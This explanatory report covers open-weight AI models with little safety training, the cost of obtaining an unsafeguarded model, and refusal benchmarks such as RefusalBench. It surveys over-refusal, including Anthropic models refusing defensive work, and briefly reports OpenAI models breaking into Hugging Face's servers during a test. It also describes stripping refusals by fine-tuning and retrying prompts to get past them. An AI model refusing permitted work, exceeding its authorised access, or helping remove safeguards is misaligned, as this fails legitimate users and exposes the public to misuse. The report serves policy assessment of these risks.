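# Open-weight AI models released with little safety training, and what they do to the price of an unsafeguarded model

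## What an unsafeguarded open model is, and why its price matters

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers carefully train these models to refuse harmful requests before publishing them, while others do very little of this training. The price of an unsafeguarded model is the least someone must spend to get and run a model of a given capability that will help in a given harmful domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. People who want a model without safeguards can choose any developer's, so this price limits what any one developer's safeguards can achieve.

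### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm trains the network by feeding it a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights when the network makes mistakes. The weights store what the model has learned.

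When a company keeps a model's weights private, it runs the model on its own servers and sends customers only the answers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine, train it further and pass on copies. Much of this is useful. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt open models to minority languages, and users who keep sensitive data on their own devices.

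Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

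### From base model to a model that refuses

Developers build these models in stages, and what the public gets depends on the stage at which they stop. They first collect and clean a large body of text, then pre-train a model on it. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or may add more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. A base model has not been trained to refuse anything, but it is also awkward to use.

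Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant. The developer trains it on requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly (reinforcement learning). The result is called an instruction-tuned model.

Refusal training uses the same tools to teach a model to decline harmful requests. The developer collects such requests and either pairs them with answers that decline or rewards the model for declining, which changes the weights until the model refuses similar requests. The training must also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, or the model starts refusing legitimate users, a fault known as over-refusal. A model doesn't need any of this to be good at code or mathematics, so a developer can skip it, do a little, or cover only some kinds of harm.

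Safety training also leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and that removing it afterwards is hard. A model that refuses a question will often still contain the information needed to answer it.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Closed models have further safeguards outside the weights. Separate models called classifiers screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Monitoring systems flag suspicious patterns of use, and the company can ban accounts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open models for their hacking skills. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these safeguards do not carry over to open models because they require control over access to the model, which the developer permanently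 gives up on release. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can leave it off.

Evaluators now account for this split in their tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse. It tests closed models through the developer's own service and open models locally with no classifiers, because that is how a motivated person would use them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, warned when reporting its tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that a user who hosts the model can get around its safeguards, however well they stand up to clever prompts. US and UK government testers compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with American closed models whose server-side safeguards were turned off to measure full capability. NIST notes that the public versions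 of the American models keep those safeguards on.

Two safeguards, refusal training and the filtering of training data, do travel with the file because they shaped the weights. In filtering, the developer removes dangerous material before pre-training so that the model never learns it. Both safeguards may not last, however. Tampering means changing a downloaded model so that its safeguards no longer work, most often by training it further on harmful examples. Tamper resistance is how much effort that takes. The definition in *TamperTest*, a testing framework, usefully requires that the model keep its general capabilities throughout, because a model too damaged to be useful is no evidence of a good safeguard.

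Researchers usually measure the effort of removing safeguards in steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights. Ordinary refusal training does badly on this measure. Casper and colleagues report that standard methods, including "unlearning" techniques meant to delete a capability after training, have consistently failed within dozens of steps. An early attempt at a stronger defence, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), trained a model against simulated tampering so that it would learn to withstand real tampering. Researchers who propose such defences often claim that they resist thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack them, the best hold for several hundred steps, a figure that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still gave in August.

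Filtering training data looked like the exception, but it may add little or no tamper resistance of its own if a 2026 result holds up. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that filtered models of about seven billion parameters resisted up to 10,000 steps of tampering in a 2025 experiment. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that filtering was the reason. Its experiment cheaply reproduced the same apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by changing the model's parameterization (roughly, how its behaviour is encoded in the numbers).

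The dispute is over how hard it is to teach the missing material back. It is better established that filtering training data can leave a model knowing less to begin with, at least about whole fields such as biology. Casper and colleagues find filtering much less effective for simple tendencies like toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, where harmful and defensive knowledge overlap. Even in biology, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if given a relevant textbook or paper.

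### What a costly safeguard buys

Suppose one developer spends months making an open-weight model difficult to tamper with, and another releases a model of about the same ability that refuses almost nothing and is free to download. The first developer's work may then do little to prevent misuse, because anyone who wants an unsafeguarded model can use the second one.

Making one open model tamper-resistant does close to nothing to stop someone who is determined to misuse AI and knows what else is available, because that person can use an unsafeguarded model instead. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that tamper resistance stops mattering once breaking the safeguard costs more than training an equivalent model from scratch. When a ready-made alternative exists, the threshold is much lower, because breaking the safeguard only has to cost more than using the alternative. The essay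 also points to a single-defector problem. A perfect safeguard would need every developer of capable open models to adopt it, and one that declines can undo much of the benefit.

Default safeguards can still deter less sophisticated users. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds an economic model of release decisions that separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones. In the model, sophisticated adversaries remove any default safeguard and get the full capability either way. The opportunistic group is larger when access is easy, and default safeguards deter some fraction of its misuse. Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. How much of this deterrence survives when a less restricted model is easy to find depends on whether people switch to it, which refusal tests don't measure.

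The example also assumed that the two models were equally capable. If the protected model is better at the dangerous task, its safeguard makes misuse harder until a comparable model is released without one. Part of the safeguard's benefit is therefore delay, and the length of that delay depends largely on what other developers release.

### Three kinds of unsafeguarded model

People use "uncensored" for models with quite different histories. Some never had refusal training, so they have no refusals to remove. These include base models and instruction-tuned models whose developers trained them only to follow requests.

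Models with light or patchy refusals are harder to recognise. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's short hacking tasks, mainly those involving reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in the government tests.

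According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them. The closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI had to leave that benchmark incomplete. Yet NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. These findings need not conflict, because the tests differed and a model can consistently refuse the requests its developer trained it to refuse while refusing nothing in another domain.

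The remaining kind is a copy of a model that did refuse, posted by someone who has removed the refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 of these altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers. The copies sit in separate accounts and on more than one site, so taking down the original upload does not remove the model. Supply has grown quickly as software has automated the removal of refusals. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

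An assessor should distinguish altered copies from models released with few refusals because better tamper resistance would make only the altered copies rarer. An altered copy exists because somebody found the original's safeguards easy enough to remove, and everyone who downloads it afterwards avoids that work. A model released with few refusals has little to tamper with, so if careful developers improved their tamper resistance, it would become the obvious choice for anyone seeking an unsafeguarded model. Using an altered copy also requires trusting a stranger's changes, and Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification make it easier for one actor to slip in harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors.

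### The parts of the price

A user who wants an unsafeguarded model has to get the weights, remove any safeguards and run the model. The weights of an open-weight model are usually free to download. Removing the safeguards takes no work if the model never refused requests or if someone else has already stripped the copy. Otherwise, the skill, data and computing power needed depend on the safeguards.

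An open model may be free to download, but running it still costs money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), on the economics of finding software flaws, observes that open weights replace a provider's fees with the cost of computing, engineering and upkeep. The computing needed depends heavily on the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, whereas 41% of the altered models that 10a Labs catalogued have between three and eight billion, few enough to run on laptops and consumer graphics cards. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 may have no practical way to use it except by paying a company to host it.

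There is also no single price for an unsafeguarded model, because the price depends on how capable the model must be and at which tasks. Commey defines a substitute as adequate only for a specified capability, so a model might replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. In AISI's results, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks but fell below a weaker Claude model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Refusals also vary by domain.

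### Who has to judge, and in what order

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight AI, sorts the people involved into those who build and fund models, those who evaluate them and set standards, and those in government who implement and enforce the rules. The price of an unsafeguarded model matters to each group for a different reason. A developer has to decide whether to release a model and how much to spend on its safeguards. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, for example, OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open and closed models. A government evaluator wants to know what people can already do with the models in circulation. Someone reviewing a developer's risk assessment has to check that it compares the new model with the right ones. Leaving out a capable model that rarely refuses makes the new release look more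 dangerous than it is, and treating a weak model as equivalent makes it look less dangerous than it is.

The work starts with finding the released models that had little safety training, then measuring how often each complies with harmful requests and whether that rate varies by domain, kind of task and language. Comparing capabilities is worthwhile only after that, because a model that complies with everything but can do very little is a poor substitute. Refusals and capabilities together determine which models to price. Evidence on whether users stay with a less restricted model comes next. The baseline for marginal risk (the risk a release adds to what people could already do) comes last, because an error in any earlier step would affect it.

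## Finding which released models had little safety training

An assessor can't test every open-weight model, but can shorten the list by reading what each developer published with the weights. The useful items are the model card (the page that accompanies the download), the technical report, the licence, and the list of files, which shows whether the developer released a base model alongside the chat model. Sometimes these are enough to tell whether a model had little safety training, but more often they only help the assessor decide what to test first.

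### What to look for in the documents

Reading the model card is the quickest check, because developers sometimes state there that a model has no safeguards. Base and chat versions usually have separate cards, and a statement about one may not hold for the other, so the assessor should note which version the statement covers.

The relevant evidence in a technical report is a description of a training stage aimed at harmful requests. Many reports have a safety section that contains only test results, and a developer can test a model for safety without training it to refuse anything. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compares the documentation for four Chinese model families. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations, and DeepSeek added a 12-page safety report to a later, peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. For Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5,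 *Beyond DeepSeek* mentions only detailed benchmark results.

Technical reports also tend to come out after the weights. The first reports on these four families appeared between two days and two and a half weeks after launch, so a search on release day could have missed all of them.

A model's licence is not evidence of whether the model refuses harmful requests, and someone planning a crime is unlikely to obey it. But the licence can affect the price of an unsafeguarded model, because it determines which companies may legally host the model or distribute modified copies. Chinese developers have been moving towards looser terms. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba limited two sizes of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research, then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use.

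The list of released files is easy to overlook, but it may matter most because it shows whether a company published a base model alongside its chat model. Base models have no refusal training, so a company can train its chat model carefully and still publish a weakly safeguarded model on the same day. Turning a base model into an assistant doesn't take a large laboratory. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues made a chat model by fine-tuning their base model on only public datasets. It scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, against 6.65 for Meta's larger Llama 2 13B Chat.

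### What silence shows

Developers often publish nothing about refusal training, which doesn't mean they did none. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, is a useful example. It gives Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from 2025, no points for risk evaluations or for safety measures taken in post-training. The centre's rules would have given Mistral the point for safety measures if it had stated that it took none, so the zero shows only that Mistral disclosed nothing about them. The model could have had a lot of safety training or none.

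If a developer publishes nothing about safeguards, a reviewer can reasonably refuse to credit it with any, but can't conclude that the model will comply with harmful requests. A chat model can learn to refuse by accident, for instance from training data written by another company's chatbot. National rules can also lead to refusals that a developer never describes. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A Chinese model with no published safety documents might therefore decline political questions but help with hacking.

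The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A safety framework is a company's plan for managing the risks of its models, so its absence is a reason to worry about how Z.ai decides on releases. But it doesn't show that the model had little safety training, and GLM-5.2 turned out to refuse some requests, though unevenly.

### Mistral from 2023 to 2026

Mistral is the clearest case of a large developer that published models without safety training and said so. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that a former Google DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded the company in Paris in April 2023. That September, it posted a magnet link on Twitter that let anyone download its first model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, by torrent. Torrent users pass copies of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to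 take down. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explains that the file stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it.

Mistral (2023) released the model under Apache 2.0, to be used "without restrictions", along with a chat version that it described in the announcement as a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanism. On the base model's card, Mistral wrote that it was a pretrained base model and "therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms".

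The notice about the chat version on Mistral's website and the notice on Hugging Face both appeared after the model's release. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers and posted about them on Twitter. Using that list and its own tests, 404 Media reported that the model readily gave instructions for violence and drug-making and discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Its reporter then checked an archived copy of Mistral's website and found that the company had added its notice some time after Röttger's post. Because the announcement is still dated 27 September 2023, a reader today could assume that the warning was there from the first day. An assessor who needs to know what a developer disclosed at release should also check archived pages.

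The model refused some requests despite the notices. 404 Media found that it answered one question about attacking a woman but declined a similar one and suggested a therapist instead. Refusals in the public chat datasets might explain why it declined, but it isn't clear which version produced the answers, because 404 Media names the base model, while the notice that Mistral added to its website concerns the chat version.

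In Mistral's own paper on the model, Jiang and colleagues offered an optional system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before a conversation, telling the model to avoid harmful content. With the prompt in place, the chat version declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test set. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.58, compared with 6.38 when they used the system prompt Meta had written for Llama 2. A company running a customer-service bot can therefore add the safeguard with little loss in performance. Anyone else can leave it off, as they can a classifier, and the perfect refusal score doesn't apply to the model's default behavior.

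Mistral later made this approach general policy. Its *Model weights* documentation page says that the company's open models "are not tuned for safety" because it wants users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. The page directs anyone who wants a safer model to a tutorial on adding guardrails. It lists both base and instruction-tuned models, with releases up to July 2025.

One sentence covering dozens of models is good evidence of the company's intent but weaker evidence about any particular model. Later models seem more cautious. *Hannibal Mistral*, a LessWrong forum post that tested several of the company's models, found that recent releases refused more harmful requests by default, though the newer small model it tested still did poorly.

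Mistral has also been inconsistent about releasing base models. It published base versions of Mistral Small in January and March 2025, but lists none with the June update. It released both base and instruction-tuned versions of its much larger Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025, according to its legal documentation. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open such releases are, found both sets of weights public under Apache 2.0 but no information on the training data for either. For Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, Mistral's Hugging Face page offers the finished model, a compressed version and an add-on that speeds it up, but no base model.

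In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a separate safety classifier with three billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). The operator writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and supplies the text or image to check. Shieldstral returns a score for how likely the answer is to be yes, and the operator decides what score should block the content. The operator can change the rule without retraining the classifier. Mistral offers no hosted version, so operators have to run Shieldstral themselves (*Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*). Mistral thus still leaves moderation to deployers, but gives those who want it better tools.

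Mistral Large 4 is more of a break with that policy. When Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026, it said that security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would look for weaknesses in the model before the weights were released. It published the weights on 29 October. In that announcement, Mistral says the model has "built-in guardrails" that separate defensive from malicious hacking requests, and reports that the model refuses 96.6% of the malicious ones.

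A reviewer who still classes Mistral's models as "not tuned for safety" would therefore be wrong about its newest large model, at least for cyber requests. The refusal figure comes from Mistral itself and covers only those requests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, wrote the day after the release that a detailed technical report was still to come, and listed a compressed version of the weights but no base model. Mistral had acknowledged that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems and promised to tighten its safeguards over the following months, but someone who wants fewer safeguards can keep the October version.

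### DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and Grok

DeepSeek released two versions of R1 in January 2025 and documented safety training for only one of them. According to its report, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rewards for correct and properly formatted answers. R1, the chat model, went through a further stage that rewarded harmlessness as well as helpfulness. DeepSeek had already published V3-Base, the base model for both, which also has no documented safety training.

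Moonshot released Kimi K2 in base and instruction-tuned versions in July 2025, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-4.5 later that month. Alibaba published base versions of most of its smaller Qwen3 models, but not of the largest, which has 235 billion parameters.

All four companies now have newer models. Mistral's October 2026 comparisons used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had delayed. According to Cornelißen, Moonshot had promised to release the weights of another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November. Mistral's change of approach shows that an assessor can't judge these successors from the documents for Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5, and has to repeat the search for each release.

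Elon Musk's company xAI has published model weights with very little explanation. In March 2024 it released Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter base model, without a chat version. xAI described it as the raw checkpoint from pre-training, not fine-tuned for dialogue or any other use. When xAI released the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, it described the model as post-trained and explained how to run it, but the model card didn't mention any refusal training. The documentation is therefore enough to class Grok-1 as weakly safeguarded, but Grok 2 needs testing.

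### Community models trained without refusals

Individuals also release weakly safeguarded models. In 2023 many public instruction datasets consisted largely of ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, and models trained on them learned to refuse too. The software developer Eric Hartford deleted the refusals from one such dataset and trained a Llama base model on the rest. He published the model that May as WizardLM-Uncensored, saying that people could then separately add whatever alignment they wanted.

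Hartford's model never learned to refuse, unlike the altered copies that 10a Labs counted, so people could make more like it from capable base models even if chat models were tamper-resistant. Such models are easy to find because their makers usually advertise the lack of refusals on the model cards. Their capabilities are harder to determine because few makers test them thoroughly.

### Developers that document safety training

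Meta's paper on Llama 2 (July 2023) is an example of fuller documentation. Meta described fine-tuning the chat models on examples of safe answers, using human judgements of safety as a reward in reinforcement learning, and having more than 350 people probe the models for failures. It also released the base models, and warned developers to deploy them only after significant safety tuning. Meta released Llama 4 (April 2025) in both base and instruction-tuned versions too, and the model card describes safety fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned ones.

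Google takes a similar approach with Gemma. According to its Gemma 3 technical report (March 2025), Google filtered the pre-training data for safety, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to steer the chat models away from harmful output. Google also released base versions, which may have benefited from the filtering.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its model card, OpenAI filtered some harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics out of the pre-training data, then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI did not release a base model, so anyone who wants an unsafeguarded gpt-oss needs an altered copy.

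The fullest recent account of a model's safety work is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the first open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection. Its roughly 40 pages on safety cover tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, evaluations by the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular, and safety training that includes a reinforcement learning stage. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests.

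Good documentation doesn't guarantee a higher refusal rate. In Mistral's cyber tests, for example, Kimi K3 refused more often than Google's newer Gemma 4. Documents are more reliable for showing that a model had little safety training than for ruling that out. A published base model or an admission that a model has no safeguards is strong evidence, but a long safety section still needs to be checked against the model's behaviour.

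### Why some developers train lightly

Developers' most practical reason for doing little safety training is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues at Mistral asked their chat model and Llama 2 how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. With each company's system prompt in place, Mistral's model explained the command and Llama 2 declined on ethical grounds. Both answered correctly without the prompts, so the example is a fair complaint about Meta's system prompt but a poor argument against refusal training.

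Safeguarded models can refuse legitimate cyber defence work. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, and the company's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, Nolan reports, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral reports similar refusals in a test that requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, while Mistral's Large 4 scored 82%.

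These refusals hinder defenders somewhat, but that doesn't mean an open model should have no refusals. Mistral now says that Large 4 refuses nearly all malicious cyber requests and still does defensive work without unnecessary refusals. If independent testers confirm this, it will weaken the company's own earlier case for leaving safety out. Reflection's results are less encouraging, because *Beam Model Technical Report* says Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests.

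A second reason is that the right rules depend on the product. In its post on Shieldstral, Mistral says the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform. It concludes that whoever deploys the model should write the policy. This is sensible for a business that wants moderation and knows its users, but a person who downloads a model to misuse it is also the deployer, and won't write a policy.

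Research is another motive. Meta wrote in its Llama 2 paper that leaving some toxic material in the pre-training data would make the models more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. In a 2023 passage quoted by 404 Media, Mistral argued that open models would let public institutions and companies audit AI systems for flaws and detect misuse. Neither purpose requires a default chat model without refusals, since researchers could use the base model. But anyone else can download the base model too, so an assessor would face the same problem there.

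Röttger told 404 Media that Mistral had not mentioned safety in its public communications, and had either run no safety tests or chosen not to release them. Röttger said that if the company meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start. Röttger also thought Mistral had a particular duty here because it was well funded and was promoting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind. Mistral resolved the complaint about candour with its later notices, but not the question of whether it should have tested for harm before release.

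Defenders of open models argue that a chatbot only repeats what is already on the internet. 404 Media agrees that the information is online, but notes that Google puts a domestic violence hotline at the top of the results when someone asks how to kill a spouse. People have long accepted search engines that don't give the most literal answer. The defenders' argument also dates from 2023, and it applies better to a model that recites facts than to one that can carry out parts of a cyberattack.

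Some companies' arguments are about publishing weights, and would apply equally to a model with thorough refusal training. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers worry about losing access to closed models, as happened in June 2026 when a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend two of them for nearly three weeks. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated because hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Papadatos thinks developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. A reviewer weighing a developer's reasons should ask whether they justify the lack of refusal training or only the decision to publish the weights.

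### Documented safety training by family

The newest releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google need their own entries once an assessor has checked their documents.

| Family and release | Release date | Documented safety training | Base model published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | None; Mistral stated that it had no moderation mechanism | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Fine-tuning data undisclosed | Yes |
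| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Built-in guardrails for cyber requests; technical report promised | None listed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | A harmlessness stage for R1, none for R1-Zero; safety report added later | Yes (V3-Base) |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Report centres on benchmark results | Most smaller sizes, not the largest |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Report has a section on safety evaluations | Yes |
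| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | Report centres on benchmark results | Yes |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | March 2024 | None; raw pre-training checkpoint | Yes, and no chat version |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2025 | None described on the model card | No |
| WizardLM-Uncensored (community) | May 2023 | None; Hartford deleted refusals from the training data | Built on Meta's Llama base model |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial testing | Yes |
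| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Safety fine-tuning | Yes |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | Data filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Data filtering and refusal training | No |
| Beam (Reflection) | 2026 | Safety training with reinforcement learning; outside evaluations | Unconfirmed |

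## Measuring how often each model complies with harmful requests

An assessor has to send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers, because documents can't show how the model responds to them. Several groups did this in 2026 for the main open-weight families and found some models that refuse almost nothing. The groups disagree about which families are cautious, mostly because they asked about different subjects and defined compliance differently.

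### How a refusal test works

A tester needs a set of harmful requests that a safeguarded model should decline and a set of harmless requests that it should answer. Without the second set, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Ideally, the harmless requests have alarming wording, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?", an example from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026).

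The tester then sends each request to the model, often several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Some testers turn this randomness off, which makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't show what a persistent user could get. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. Anyone assessing misuse should report how many requests got an answer on any run, as well as the average compliance rate.

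The next step is to label each response. People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so testers usually have another language model, called the judge, sort them by written criteria. Searching the responses for phrases such as "I can't help with that" takes less computation but misses refusals in unusual wording. With either method, people should check a sample by hand.

Good tests also include control requests, which are so plainly harmful that any safeguarded model should refuse them. They make the other results easier to interpret. A model that answers most questions about dangerous pathogens might be good at telling research from misuse, or it might never refuse anything. If it answers the controls too, it probably never refuses.

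### Refusal rates and Youden's J

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines, so it means little unless the tester says which requests were used. On harmless requests, it is called the over-refusal rate. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. The refusal and compliance rates on harmful requests may not add up to 100%, because the model can also give a partial, evasive or useless answer.

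Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing, combines the two sets in one number:

J = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

A model scores 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, 0 if it refuses both equally often, and below 0 if it refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models refused biology requests. Grok 4.20, a closed model from xAI, refused all the control requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones, so its J is 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 1.3% of the controls and none of the harmless requests, for a J of 0.013. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 also scored close to zero, at 0.085, because it refused 91.5% of the harmless requests as well as every control.

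J is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but it is a poor guide to which model a malicious user would choose. Llama 3.3 70B would help such a user with almost anything in this test and Kimi K2.6 with almost nothing, yet their J scores differ by only 0.07. In estimating the price of an unsafeguarded model, the harmful-compliance rate matters most, but over-refusal matters too because people planning misuse also need help with many harmless steps.

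Developers' own figures can go into the same formula. Reflection's rates for its Beam model give a J of about 0.70, but this score isn't directly comparable with the others because the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts answers that "pivot" away from a harmful request as refusals and averages over the turns of a conversation.

### RefusalBench

Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company, wanted to know which models biologists can rely on for protein design, so Weidener and colleagues there wrote 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. The prompts in a bundle set the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target differs. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein. The borderline version uses a target from a pathogen that laboratories handle under strict containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use version involves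 a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. If a model refuses one prompt in a bundle and answers another, the target is probably the reason.

In May 2026, the researchers ran each prompt five times on 19 models. They used a short system prompt to tell each model to act as a biology research assistant and answer as completely as possible. Three judge models placed almost every response on a five-step scale: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (deflecting or answering a different question), direct refusal, and no usable response. The researchers used the majority label.

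Strict refusals, which include both direct and indirect refusals, ranged from 0.1% of responses for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. A low rate is not necessarily a fault, because a third of the prompts are benign and even the dual-use ones describe legitimate research.

The 15 control prompts are a fairer test of safeguards. Each is a request for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The researchers expected a well-safeguarded model to refuse at least 95% of the time, and eight models did. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 runs. With so few runs, the true refusal rate could be as high as 7%, which would still leave the three models with almost no safeguards in this domain. Meta documented safety training for both Llama 2 and Llama 4, so an assessor going by the company's record might have expected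 Llama 3.3 to refuse more often.

| Model | Control prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Partial help on dual-use prompts | Benign prompts refused | J (controls − benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (closed) | 100% | 81.7% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 0.970 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 91.5% | 0.085 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B (NVIDIA) | 89.3% | 6.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% | 0.889 |
| GLM-5 | 73.3% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 0.4% | 0.729 |
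| Qwen3 Next 80B | 48.0% | 8.9% | 16.2% | 2.6% | 0.454 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.7% | 0.0% | 36.2% | 0.4% | 0.142 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.013 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 0.009 |

Nemotron 3 Super and GLM-5 both refuse most openly harmful requests, but fewer than one in ten of the dual-use prompts. Someone who presents a dangerous project as ordinary research might therefore get help from either model. In later tests by SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which fits this pattern.

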